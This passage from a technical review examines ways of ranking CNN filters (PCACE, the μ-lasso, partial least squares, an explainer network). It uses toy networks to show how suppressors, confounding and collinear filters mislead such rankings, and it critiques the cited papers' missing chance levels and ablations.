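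where $Y$ is the logit, the $X_i$ are the predictors, and $\Theta$ and the $\phi_i$ are curves that the algorithm estimates from the data. Ordinary regression is the special case in which $\Theta$ leaves $Y$ unchanged and every $\phi_i$ is a straight line. ACE picks the curves that make the mean square of $\varepsilon$ as small as possible while the variance of $\Theta(Y)$ stays at 1. (Without that condition, curves that are zero everywhere would fit perfectly.) These curves also maximise the correlation between $\Theta(Y)$ and the sum of the $\phi_i$, and statisticians call the result the maximal correlation.

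Casacuberta and colleagues allow curved relationships because the network's activation functions, such as the ReLU, aren't linear. If activations of 0, 1 and 2 go with logits of 0, 1 and 0, the ordinary correlation is zero. Transforming the activations with a curve that gives 0 and 2 the same value, and 1 a higher value, raises the correlation to 1.

The steps for one filter are:

1. Run a set of images, usually all of one class, through the network. Record every cell of the filter's map and the logit of the correct class.
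2. Use PCA to replace the cells with a smaller number of components. Each component is a weighted sum of cells, and PCA keeps the components that vary most across the images.
3. Hold the $\phi_i$ fixed and set $\Theta(Y)$ to the average of their sum among images with similar logits, rescaled to a variance of 1.
4. For each component in turn, set $\phi_i$ to the average of whatever part of $\Theta(Y)$ the other components leave unexplained, among images with similar values of that component.
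5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling, and take the absolute value of the final correlation as the score.

PCACE applies PCA before ACE because even a small map has hundreds of cells, which would make ACE slow, and because ACE can fail with a division by zero when a cell barely varies.

A high score doesn't show whether the filter goes with a higher or a lower logit. Flipping the sign of every $\phi_i$ turns a negative correlation into a positive one, so a true maximal correlation is never negative. Casacuberta and colleagues mention a few negative values before they take absolute values, perhaps because ACE hadn't converged for those filters. They use the logit instead of the probability because softmax squeezes its outputs into the range from 0 to 1. That matters less here than in a linear regression, since $\Theta$ can undo the squeeze.

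PCACE uses the whole map because a mean or a maximum neglects the range of values within it. But PCA can discard the information that the mean would have kept. Suppose a 2×2 map always has one bright spot, in a random corner, with a strength of 1 or 2, and the logit equals that strength. The mean of the map then predicts the logit perfectly, but it is also the direction in which the four cells vary least, with a variance of 0.0625 against 0.625 in any perpendicular direction. Keeping half of the components therefore discards the mean, and ACE has to recover the logit from the remaining components with more complicated curves, if it can.

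### Digits and photographs

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the first convolutional layer of a small network. Each map in that layer has 26 × 26 = 676 cells. Casacuberta's team ranked the filters separately for each digit, using 500 training images per digit. Many of the top filters responded to the edges and surroundings of the digit rather than its overall shape. The same filters barely activated on "ideal" digits, synthetic images that an optimiser produces by adjusting pixels to raise the logit of a class.

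On ImageNet, the team ranked the filters of every convolutional layer in ResNet-18 and VGG-16, using 300 images per class. The top filters again mostly responded to edges or neighbouring objects. For the class "Egyptian cat", the filter that ranked second in the first layer of ResNet-18 responds to whatever is next to the cat, while a filter that consistently responds to the cat ranked last.

When every image shows a cat, a filter that responds equally to all cats has little variation to correlate with the cat logit. The ranking therefore shows which filters are associated with a higher cat logit among images of cats, and a different choice of images could reverse it.

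The team found no relation between the rankings for different classes, and concluded that class rankings don't combine into a global one. Networks may well use different filters for different classes, but the rankings would also be unrelated if the scores were mostly noise. The paper doesn't test which explanation is right. Ranking the filters twice, on two halves of one class's images, would be enough to tell them apart.

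### The level of chance

The highest score for "Egyptian cat" was below 0.32 in the first layer of VGG-16 and above 0.65 in a late layer. As with R-squared in Yang's ResNet, whether these scores are high depends on the number of predictors, which here are the components passed to ACE. For ImageNet, the paper says only that PCA reduced the matrix by half.

That is hard to reconcile with the scores. A map in the first layer of VGG-16 has 224 × 224 = 50,176 cells, but 300 images can differ in at most 299 directions, so there aren't 25,088 components (half the number of cells) to keep. If "half" means 150 components, least squares would fit random logits with an expected R-squared of 150/299, or about 0.50, which is a correlation of about 0.71. ACE should do at least as well, since its curves include straight lines. Yet the best filter in that layer scored less than half of that. The team probably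 kept far fewer components, or computed the score in a way the paper doesn't describe.

In the last block of VGG-16, a map has 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Using half that number of components, 98, would give a chance correlation of about 0.57, which is uncomfortably close to 0.65. Deeper filters may really be more closely related to the logit, as their position would suggest. Casacuberta and colleagues also argue that scores are comparable across layers because they all lie between 0 and 1, but they are comparable only if the chance level is the same in each layer.

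Either a permutation test, with the logits shuffled among the images, or a correlation computed on held-out images would settle most of this. The paper reports neither. It also reports no ablation, because the team considers removing units one by one too computationally intensive, and it leaves pruning to future work. Ablating a whole network does take a lot of computation, but switching off only the top five and bottom five filters of one layer would take ten extra runs per image.

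### The tree filter and confounding

The last application is a modified ResNet-18 that predicts a location's annual level of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant, from street photographs of London. Casacuberta's team scored the network's filters on 300 images from the most polluted tenth of the city. Channel 45 of the first layer, which ranked second, responds to trees, even very small ones, although the network was first trained on ImageNet, which has no "tree" class. The lowest-ranked filters don't respond to trees. The team considers trees a sensible predictor of pollution, so it counts the result as evidence that the ranking works.

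A first-layer filter in a standard ResNet-18 covers only 7 × 7 pixels, so channel 45 more likely detects a colour or texture common in foliage than trees themselves. Confounding is a larger problem. The layout of a street affects how many trees appear in the photograph and how much road and traffic appear. The network might estimate pollution from the road alone, and the class activation maps for the same photographs tend to highlight parts of the road. If streets with more trees have less traffic, channel 45's activation will rise as the predicted pollution falls, and PCACE will give the channel a high score whether or not the network uses it.

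*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal claims such associations support. When two variables are dependent, one causes the other or they share a common cause. A researcher who randomises the stimulus a person sees can rule out a common cause, so any dependence between the stimulus and the brain activity is an effect of the stimulus. The dependence between recorded brain activity and a later response remains ambiguous, because the researcher did not randomise the activity.

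The same rules apply to channel 45. If an analyst pasted trees into randomly chosen photographs and the channel responded, that would show that trees activate it. Correlating the channel's activation with the predicted pollution can't show that the channel affects the prediction, however many photographs the analyst adds. But unlike most brain researchers, the analyst can switch the channel off and see whether the prediction changes.

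### A filter that does nothing and a filter that scores nothing

A small network shows that the error can go in either direction. Let *s* be a signal, say a boat, and *n* a background, say water. Each is present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other. Filter *a* responds to both, so *a* = *s* + *n*. Filter *b* responds only to the background, so *b* = *n*. Filter *c* responds only to the signal, so *c* = *s*, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The logit is *a* − *b*, which equals *s*.

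| Image | *a* | *b* | *c* | Logit | Logit with *b* switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

| Filter | Marginal correlation | Weight in the network | Mean ablation effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.71 | 1 | −1 |
| *b* | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

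A ranking by correlation puts *c* first, although the network does not use it. (A real filter would copy the signal with small errors, so its correlation would be just below 1.) The ranking puts *b* last, but if the network outputs "boat" whenever the logit is above 0.5, switching *b* off makes the network misclassify the background-only image, one of the four.

ACE's curves can't reveal *b*'s effect on the logit. The logit is 0 on half of the images with *b* = 0 and on half of those with *b* = 1, so *b* and the logit are independent, and no transformation of either can make them correlate. The curves can capture a nonlinear relation between one filter and the logit, but not a relation that appears only in combination with another filter.

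A regression of the logit on *a* and *b* together does give the weights 1 and −1, because it compares images that have the same *a*. Of the two images with *a* = 1, the one with the higher *b* has the lower logit. Weichwald and colleagues describe the general rule that two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is held fixed. If *c* is added to the regression, the weights are no longer unique, because *c* equals *a* − *b* exactly and a weight of 1 on *c* alone fits just as well.

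Scoring filters one at a time can even miss every filter that matters. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives an example with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent and symmetric around zero. The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The three features together determine the class, because $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$, but each feature alone carries no information about it.

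### Suppressors in brains and in networks

Filter *b* is a suppressor, and much of the advice on suppressors comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels and two experimental conditions. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and channel 2 helps to cancel it. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

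Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to score each channel by its covariance with the classifier's output. Channel 2's noise has a variance of 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30 with the noise in channel 1, so its score is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0. They also prove that for a least-squares fit to a single target, these scores equal each channel's covariance with the target, up to a common factor. An analyst who fits a joint regression on filters and then applies the remedy therefore gets the same scores as from taking one filter at a time, and could have skipped the regression. According to Haufe and colleagues, forcing most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because the best model may need the suppressor.

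PCACE resembles the searchlight method from that field, in which researchers fit a classifier to a small region around each point in the brain and interpret its accuracy rather than its weights. Haufe and colleagues accept high accuracy as a sign that the region contains information about the condition. A high PCACE score that clearly exceeds chance similarly supports the claim that the map contains information about the logit.

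*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* compares such scores on artificial 8×8 images. The signal is in the two left corners and a distractor is in the two upper corners, so the right half of the image has no relation to the class. With a strong signal, the covariance-based scores separated signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly. Permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values among the images and measures how much worse the predictions get, did little better than chance. Correlations did almost as well as covariances but varied more, because noise in the corner where signal and distractor overlap lowers the correlation but doesn't change the covariance. PCACE scores are correlations, so noise in a map should lower them too.

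The benchmark, however, counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Permutation importance measures what the model relies on, so it inevitably scored lower for identifying suppressors that the model uses.

This difference matters more for filters than for brain recordings. The weights that Haufe and colleagues warn about belong to a classifier that researchers built afterwards, and the brain itself need not subtract channel 2 from channel 1. The toy network does subtract *b*, so the weight of −1 on *b* correctly describes its computation.

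*Explainable AI needs formalization*, whose first author is also Haufe, questions what "using a feature" means. In its version of the subtraction example, a change in the background alters both features but leaves the output unchanged. Adding water to a photograph therefore doesn't change the toy network's boat logit, although zeroing *b* does. A ranking of filters needs interventions on the filters, such as zeroing *b*, rather than on the content of the image.

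### Noisy copies of one image

Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, also correlate one filter at a time with the output, but over perturbed copies of a single image. They multiply each pixel by a random factor close to 1, make 50 copies in this way, and take the absolute correlation between the filter's activation and the output. The result is a local explanation. (The printed formula correlates a whole feature map with a single number, and doesn't specify the map summary.)

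Using copies of one photograph removes the confounding in the London example, because no copy has more trees than another. Some confounding remains because the noise on a pixel reaches many filters at once, so the idle copy *c* would still correlate almost perfectly with the logit. If the noise in the signal and the noise in the background are independent, *b* would still score about zero. With only 50 copies of the photograph, the highest absolute correlation among 256 filters unrelated to the output would typically be about 0.4 by chance.

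Lengerich's team tested the method on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise images of people. They took the top five filters in each of seven layers and traced each to a patch of the image. Over five test images, 93% of the patches contained part of a person. Ranking filters by the sum of their outgoing weights, which ignores the image, gave 94%, and a rival score, which favours filters whose activation stays stable across the copies, gave 96%. A small classifier trained on the top five patches reached an accuracy of 70.5% with the correlation score and 94% with the stability score. With the top 20 patches, the correlation score did better, at 93.1% against 90.1%.

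The team says the correlation score selects filters that have a large influence on the output. That is a causal claim, and overlap with a person in the photograph can't establish it. They could have tested it directly by switching off the 35 selected filters one at a time, which would have taken 35 extra runs per image.

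## Regression on many correlated filters: the μ-lasso and partial least squares

Fitting all the filters together can reveal a suppressor that scoring each filter separately misses, as the regression on *a* and *b* did. But the filters in a trained network often vary too closely together across the images for the regression to separate their effects.

### Why filters respond together

Ordinary training doesn't prevent a layer from learning the same pattern twice, so it may contain two nearly identical edge detectors. Filters in one layer also receive the same input maps, and a high-contrast photograph raises most of their responses at once. In late layers, filters that detect different parts of the same class are also correlated. A filter for dogs' ears and a filter for dogs' tails, for example, both respond when the picture shows a dog. Suppose half the images show dogs, and each filter's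 summary averages 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, varying independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the two filters is then 0.96 over the whole dataset but zero among the dog images alone.

The variance inflation factor measures what this costs. To compute it for filter *k*, regress that filter's summary on the summaries of all the other filters, and call the R-squared of this regression $R_k^2$. Then

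$$\text{VIF}_k = \frac{1}{1 - R_k^2}$$

Collinearity multiplies the variance of the filter's coefficient by this factor, relative to what it would be if the filter varied as much but were uncorrelated with the others. For the ear and tail filters the factor is about 13, which makes the standard errors 3.6 times larger. With ten such dog filters it rises to 23, although no two of them correlate more strongly than before, so pairwise correlations understate the problem. Once there are as many filters as images, the other filters generally predict each filter perfectly and the factor is infinite.

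A high variance inflation factor is harmless if the regression has no error. For example, in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, least squares recovers the linear layer's weights even with a factor of 1,000. In earlier layers, the part of the logit that a linear formula misses acts as error, and a high factor amplifies its effect on the estimated coefficients.

### Two identical filters

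The extreme case is a pair of filters, F and G, with identical activations on every image. The network multiplies F by 3 and G by −1, so an activation of *x* gives a logit of 3*x* − *x* = 2*x*. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 reproduce this logit, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 100 and −98. More images don't narrow the choice if F and G have identical activations on those too.

Ridge regression returns about 1 and 1, the same even split it gave filters A and C in the toy network. The lasso is a regression that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It penalises 1 and 1, 2 and 0, and 0 and 2 equally, since the absolute values add up to 2 each time, so the pair an analyst gets may depend on the software. The lasso can't return 3 and −1, because their absolute values add up to 4.

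The next table shows how much each fit predicts the logit will change if a filter is removed when the activation is 1, ignoring the slight shrinkage from a light penalty.

| | F | G | Remove F | Remove G | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 3 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Ridge | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Lasso, all on F | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Lasso, all on G | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

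Every row predicts the logit perfectly, but ridge gives G the wrong sign, since removing G raises the logit. If the lasso puts all the weight on G, F appears to have no effect, although removing F lowers the logit from 2 to −1. All four rows correctly predict the effect of removing both filters, but the regression is unreliable for the effect of removing either one alone.

Real filters are rarely identical, and in principle any difference between two filters lets regression separate their coefficients, but the estimates are poor when the difference is small. The logit $3x_F - x_G$ equals the sum of the two activations plus twice their difference, and only the difference separates F from G. Suppose that over 1,000 images the standard deviation is 1 for each activation, 0.01 for their difference, and 0.5 for the part of the logit that the linear formula misses. The variance inflation factor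 is then about 10,000, and G's least-squares coefficient has a standard error of 1.6 and comes out positive in about a quarter of samples. Ridge regression with λ = 1 does worse. Even when the linear formula is exact, it returns coefficients of about 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 3 and −1, because the activations differ so little that the penalty pulls the two coefficients almost together.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) compares least squares with the lasso when predictors outnumber observations. Least squares then has solutions that give the same variable coefficients of opposite sign. Lasso solutions with the same penalty never do this, and they make the same predictions, but they can differ in which variables have nonzero coefficients. In an example with five observations and ten variables, one algorithm gives the second, third and fourth variables coefficients of 0.620,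 0.375 and 0.497, while another gives them 0.869, 0.624 and 0. The fourth variable therefore looks about as important as the other two under the first algorithm and irrelevant under the second.

Tibshirani also reviews a proof that the lasso solution is unique, with probability one, if the predictors come from a continuous distribution. Uniqueness does not guarantee a reliable filter ranking, because the solution can still switch from F to G when the images change. Similarly, a sign shared by all solutions can still be wrong.

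### The μ-lasso on a whole network

Oramas and colleagues fit a lasso to the filters of every layer at once, leaving out only the layers that directly produce the class scores. For each image they take the L2 norm of every feature map and divide it by the sum of the norms in its layer, to make up for the layers' different widths. They then join the results into one long vector $x_i$. The target $l_{ij}$ is 1 if image *i* belongs to class *j* and 0 otherwise. For each class, the μ-lasso finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise

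$$\sum_i (w_j \cdot x_i - l_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |w_{jk}| \le \mu$$

μ limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and a smaller μ generally leaves fewer nonzero weights. This is the lasso with a constraint instead of a penalty. A filter counts as relevant to a class if its weight for that class isn't zero.

Dividing by the layer's sum makes each predictor depend on the other filters in its layer. If a layer has two filters, each with norm 2, both predictors are 0.5. If the second norm rises to 6, the first predictor drops to 0.25, although the first filter responds as before. The division also creates exact collinearity, because the predictors from each layer add up to 1 on every image. Any one of them therefore equals the total of another layer minus the rest of its own layer. Tibshirani names processed measurements as a case where the lasso solution may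 not be unique.

The same filter can also enter the regression several times. Oramas's team counts 21 layers in VGG-F, the network they use for ImageNet, and describes 15 of them as convolutional. VGG-F has only five convolutional layers, so the 15 presumably include the ReLU, normalisation and pooling steps that follow them. A single filter would then supply up to four predictors. Because the regression covers all layers, it also holds later filters fixed when it estimates an early filter's coefficient, even if the early filter affects the output only through them.

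The team ran the selection once on all layers and once on the convolutional layers alone:

| Dataset | μ | Selected from all layers | Selected from convolutional layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 46 | 28 |
| ImageNet-Cats | 10 | 92 | 101 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 5 | 9,985 | 7,760 |

For ImageNet, this is about ten times the number of classes. Most of those features come from fully connected layers, where each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input and produces a single number instead of a map. These units are not convolutional filters, so the method ranks a broader set of features than the term "filter" suggests.

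The row for the cats shows how much a filter's selection depends on what else is in the regression. The full selection has 92 members in total, so at least nine convolutional filters were selected only when the fully connected layers were excluded. Oramas's team attributes such differences to redundant or missing information in the two pools. If that is right, which is plausible, a filter with a weight of zero may still be important, because others in the regression may carry the same information.

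### Labels instead of outputs

The target in this regression is the correct label, not the network's output, so the weights measure how well the filters indicate the true class, which can differ from how much the network uses them. For example, a dataset might contain ten photographs of boats and ten of other things. A hull filter responds to all ten boats and nothing else, while a water filter responds to eight of the boats and one other photograph. The network does not use the hull filter and outputs "boat" exactly when the water filter responds. Regressing the label on the two filters gives the hull filter a weight of 1 and the water filter a weight of 0. Regressing the network's output on them reverses these weights.

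The two targets are nearly the same for an accurate network, so the choice matters less. It matters most for images the network gets wrong, which are often the ones an analyst wants to understand. *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (2023), a follow-up that Oramas co-wrote, uses the predicted class to choose which set of weights to display for a test image. It doesn't list the regression target among its changes to the method.

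### Removing the selected filters

Oramas and colleagues also switched off the filters they selected, which neither Yang's nor Casacuberta's team did with theirs. They set the filters to zero in decreasing order of weight and tracked the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell as they removed more filters, and it fell further for filters selected from all layers than for those selected from convolutional layers. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters had minimal effect, averaged over ten draws.

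This is good evidence that the network relies on the selected set, but poor evidence for the order within it, because removing F and G together lowers the logit by the same amount whatever their separate coefficients are. Accuracy would probably decline under most orders. Removing the same filters in reverse order would be a fair test, since accuracy should then fall more slowly at first if the ranking is right. The random comparison is also rather lenient, because a random draw from the whole network falls mostly on its widest layers, where one unit among thousands may matter little. A stricter comparison would match the number of selected filters in each layer.

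The team repeated the experiment with a network that predicts which of 12 cities a fashion photograph comes from. People were right about 12% of the time on this task, compared with 8% for random guessing, and the network did far better. With μ = 10, the method selected 120 features. Those for Los Angeles and Miami respond to bare legs and skin, and some of those for Melbourne respond to vegetation. As before, removing the selected features lowered accuracy a lot, so here the regression does seem to have found cues that the network uses and people overlook, even though the regression's target was the label.

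*Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2024) tested how stable the selection is by rerunning it on 5% to 50% of ImageNet's training images, with three larger networks. The paper compares the selected indices layer by layer for ResNet-18, where the selections differed most from the full-data selection in the deeper layers. This fits the ear and tail example, in which filters for one class can substitute for each other. The filters that differed still responded to relevant parts of the objects.

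They also compared the maps that the two selections produce, using an angle that is 0 for identical representations and at most π. The average angle was between 0.003 and 0.033, compared with 0.5 or more for two rival methods that learn combinations of filters. But filters that appear in both selections contribute identical maps, and the two sets of maps are aligned as closely as possible before the angle is measured. The angle can therefore be small even if the lasso replaces one filter with a near-duplicate. A small angle shows that the selected filters *together* carry similar information, but it does not measure whether each filter keeps its rank.

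### Flowers with known differences

Oramas and colleagues made an8Flower, a set of computer-generated pictures of a potted plant, to test explanations against a known answer. They chose which part of the plant distinguishes the classes. One version has six classes that differ only in the colour of the flower. Another adds six classes in which the same colours appear on the stem, so a network has to combine the colour with its location. In a third version, the two classes differ in having balls on the flower or thorns on the stem. The team rendered each plant from 40 angles, cropped every picture in five ways and rotated each crop by five angles, which makes 1,000 images per class. Each image has a mask that marks the distinguishing part.

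The score is the overlap between the heat map and the mask, divided by the area that the two cover together. A heat map that covers the whole mask and an equally large area outside it scores 50%. Since the result depends on how bright a pixel must be to count, the team used the area under the curve over different thresholds. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, give these averages, in per cent:

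| Method | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| μ-lasso selection with their heat maps | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Deconvolution with guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Enlarged activation maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |

The method from Oramas's team comes first, but only by about one point. The runner-up traces activations back to the pixels, and Oramas's team draws its heat maps with a modified version of the same technique that reduces grid-like artefacts. Much of the score may therefore come from the drawing technique and not from the choice of filters. Repeating the comparison with the same drawing technique but randomly selected filters would separate the two effects.

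A mask also can't show which filters the network uses. If a layer has two filters for red petals and the network uses only one, a heat map from either will cover the flower. The follow-up *Protocol* has the same limit. It scores heat maps by how well they cover annotated parts of birds and faces, and μ-lasso selection scored higher than two other methods on most of the networks. High coverage supports the view that the selected filters respond to recognisable parts.

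### Partial least squares

The lasso tends to keep one filter from a correlated group. Partial least squares instead combines the filters into a few weighted sums, called latent components, that have a high covariance with the target. PCA builds its components without using the target.

Jordao, Kloss and colleagues (2018), in *Pruning Deep Networks using Partial Least Squares*, use it to decide which filters to delete from a network. Their target is again the class label. The steps are:

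1. Reduce every filter's map to its maximum. (They also tried the mean and a coarser grid of maxima, and accuracy fell most slowly with the single maximum.)
2. Find the weights $w_1$, with a fixed length of 1, for which the weighted sum $t_1 = Xw_1$ has the largest covariance with the target. For a single target, each filter's weight is then proportional to its own covariance with the target.
3. Subtract from the filters and the target whatever $t_1$ predicts about them.
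4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains to get the next component. Jordao's team uses two.

A score called Variable Importance in Projection then summarises each filter's part in the components:

$$\text{VIP}_j = \sqrt{\frac{d \sum_i S_i \left( w_{ij} / \lVert w_i \rVert \right)^2}{\sum_i S_i}}$$

Here *d* is the number of filters, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of filter *j* in component *i*, and $S_i$ is the amount of variation in the target that component *i* explains. The squared scores average 1, so a filter above 1 matters more than average. (The paper prints the square on the length $\lVert w_i \rVert$ alone. This is probably a misprint, as negative weights would then cancel positive ones.)

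F and G always receive the same score, so the ranking doesn't flip between them as it can with the lasso. Equal scores also can't show that the network adds one filter and subtracts the other, and squaring the weights removes the sign anyway.

The boat network with filters *a*, *b* and *c* is a better test. It computes *a* − *b* and does not use *c*, which is a copy of the signal. With the logit as the regression target, the first component explains 80% of the logit's variation and the second explains the remaining 20%.

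| Filter | Weight in the network | Weight in component 1 | Weight in component 2 | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.71 | −0.41 | 1.14 |
| *b* | −1 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.63 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.14 |

The first component leaves out *b*, as a marginal correlation would. The second includes it because *b* helps to explain the residual. This improves on scoring filters one at a time, and without *c* in the regression, *a* and *b* would both score exactly 1, consistent with their equal and opposite weights. With *c* included, however, that idle filter ties for first place and *b* comes last. Pruning by this score would delete *b* and keep *c*, even though the network uses *b* and not *c*.

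### Accuracy after retraining

Jordao's team removes the 10% of filters with the lowest scores, trains the smaller network further (fine-tuning), then computes new scores and repeats. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, five rounds removed 40% of the filters and 67% of the arithmetic, and accuracy rose by more than half a percentage point. Ten rounds removed 65% of the filters and about 90% of the arithmetic, and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. On ImageNet, five rounds removed 59% of the arithmetic and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

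This works well for making networks smaller, but it is weak evidence about what the filters did in the original network, because fine-tuning lets the remaining filters compensate for the removed ones. Without G, the logit is 3*x* instead of 2*x*, and further training can restore it by lowering F's weight from 3 to 2. Without F, the logit is −*x*, and training can restore it by changing G's weight from −1 to 2. The original logit can therefore be recovered whichever filter is removed, even though the two filters had opposite effects in the original network.

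The comparison with other criteria points the same way. Each criterion removed 10% of the filters, and one stage of fine-tuning followed:

| Criterion for removal | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Partial least squares with VIP | 0.89 |
| Share of zeros in the filter's activations | 0.70 |
| Sum of the filter's absolute weights | 0.69 |
| Infinity feature selection | 0.69 |
| Infinity latent feature selection | 0.65 |

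Jordao and colleagues conclude that their criterion suits pruning best because it keeps the filters most closely related to the labels. But the results in the table differ by at most 0.24 percentage points, or 24 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set. The sum of absolute weights, which uses no images, comes within 0.2 points of the best result. Since accuracy rose under every criterion, part of the gain may come from the extra training. The table has no results for random removal or for fine-tuning the intact network.

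The results for larger cuts suggest how much the retraining contributes. Removing 65% of the filters in ten rounds lowered accuracy by 1.56 points, while removing the same share at once, from a single ranking, lowered it by 20.21. Only the first of the ten rankings describes the original network, because each later one is made after the network has adapted to earlier removals. The accuracy directly after the first removal, before any fine-tuning, would be more informative about the original filters.

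### An explainer that relies on a few filters

Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, a paper from the 2019 ICCV conference, take the network's own logit as the target and let the weights vary from image to image. They train a second network, the explainer, which looks at an image *I* and outputs one weight per filter, so that

$$\hat y \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i(I)\, y_i$$

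Here $\hat y$ is the logit, $y_i$ is the sum of filter *i*'s activations and $\alpha_i(I)$ is its weight for this image. The product $\alpha_i y_i$ counts as the filter's contribution. They use networks whose last convolutional filters each respond to one part of an animal, so they can label the filters and add up the contributions of the head, the torso and so on.

Letting the weights vary between images makes the problem much less determined than an ordinary regression. Suppose the logit is 6, *b* is 0, and the head, torso and leg filters have activations of 2, 3 and 1. Weights of (1, 1, 1), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) all give 6. Each image supplies one equation for 256 or 512 weights, and the only other constraint is that a single explainer must produce the weights for every image. The problem therefore arises even when the filters are uncorrelated. When Chen's team trained the explainer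 only to match the logit, it typically gave large contributions to very few filters and neglected most of the strongly activated ones. They call this biased interpretation.

To address this, they add a second loss term that pulls the weights towards a rough prior, the average gradient of the logit with respect to each filter's activations. For the animal networks, the term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights, after scaling each set to add up to 1. For a second experiment, on attributes of faces, it is the squared distance between the two sets after scaling each to length 1. The term is multiplied by β/√*t* in training epoch *t*, so with β = 10 the multiplier falls from 10 in the first epoch to 1 by epoch 100. This lets the prior guide early training before matching the logit becomes the dominant goal.

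To check the result, Chen and colleagues switched off all the filters of one part at a time in the dog networks and divided the logit among the parts in proportion to how much it dropped. The average error of the explainer's part contributions, relative to the logit, was 0.164 without the prior, 0.100 with β = 10 and 0.089 with β = 25. For the eyes, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.181. This shows that an explainer can match the output and still divide the credit badly. They say the prior makes the match to the logit a little worse. In their results, this holds for most of the face attributes, but the match improved for all four types of animal network.

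The result is limited in three ways. The team's other measure of correctness, an entropy score, uses the prior weights to approximate the true contributions, so an explainer that stays near the prior will tend to do well on it. The ablation test doesn't have that problem, but the team compares the full method only with an explainer trained without the prior. The gradients alone, with no explainer, might have done about as well. In the animal experiment, the team also replaces negative prior weights with zero and allows only positive weights in the explainer, on the grounds that finding a dog's head should always count in favour of "dog". This explainer can't represent suppressors like G, which has a weight of −1.

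### Groups, votes and ranges

An analyst can handle collinearity by grouping filters that respond together, averaging their summaries (after putting them on a common scale) and fitting one coefficient per group instead of one per filter. For F and G, this gives the average a coefficient of 2, which correctly predicts the effect of removing both. Chen's team does something similar when it adds up contributions by body part. However, a group can hide members with opposite effects, and the groups depend on the images. The ear and tail filters fall into one group on a mixed dataset, but not on dogs alone.

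Stability selection keeps the individual filters. It reruns the lasso on many random subsets of the images and scores each filter by the share of runs that give it a nonzero coefficient. Correlated filters divide these selections between them, which lowers their scores. If each run picks either F or G at random, both score about 50% and rank below a weaker filter that has no near-duplicate and enters 80% of the runs. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the lasso tends to choose only one member of a highly correlated group, and that stability selection therefore tends to rank such features below others with a weaker signal. Counting the runs that pick *any* member of a group fixes this, and F and G then score 100% as a pair.

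*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) criticises cluster stability selection because its performance and interpretation depend on clusters that the analyst must supply in advance. The paper proposes looking for several stable models instead of one and describing how they relate. It also measures the similarity of models on a continuous scale, because an exact comparison treats a model with F and a model with G as having nothing in common, even though they make the same predictions.

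For filters, reporting several models seems more honest than reporting one ranking, but it may be unwieldy. With 20 pairs of near-duplicates, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one filter from each pair. A range for each coefficient is more compact. Tibshirani shows how to compute the lowest and highest values that each coefficient takes among all the lasso solutions for a given penalty. These ranges separate the variables that every solution includes from those that some solutions leave out. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) similarly describes a whole set of solutions by two conditions: they make the same predictions, and no coefficient changes sign between them.

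The usefulness of these ranges still depends on the penalty. With a light penalty, the lasso's range for both F and G runs from 0 to about 2. This correctly implies that either one could be dropped from the regression, but the true weights, 3 and −1, lie outside the range. Least squares without a penalty allows every pair of weights that adds up to 2, including the true pair, so its ranges are infinite. Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values to 4 would give a range from −1 to 3 for each filter, but the data provide no basis for choosing 4. To get separate coefficients for F and G, an analyst has to make them vary separately, for instance by randomly switching off one while the other stays on.

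## One network explained with two image collections

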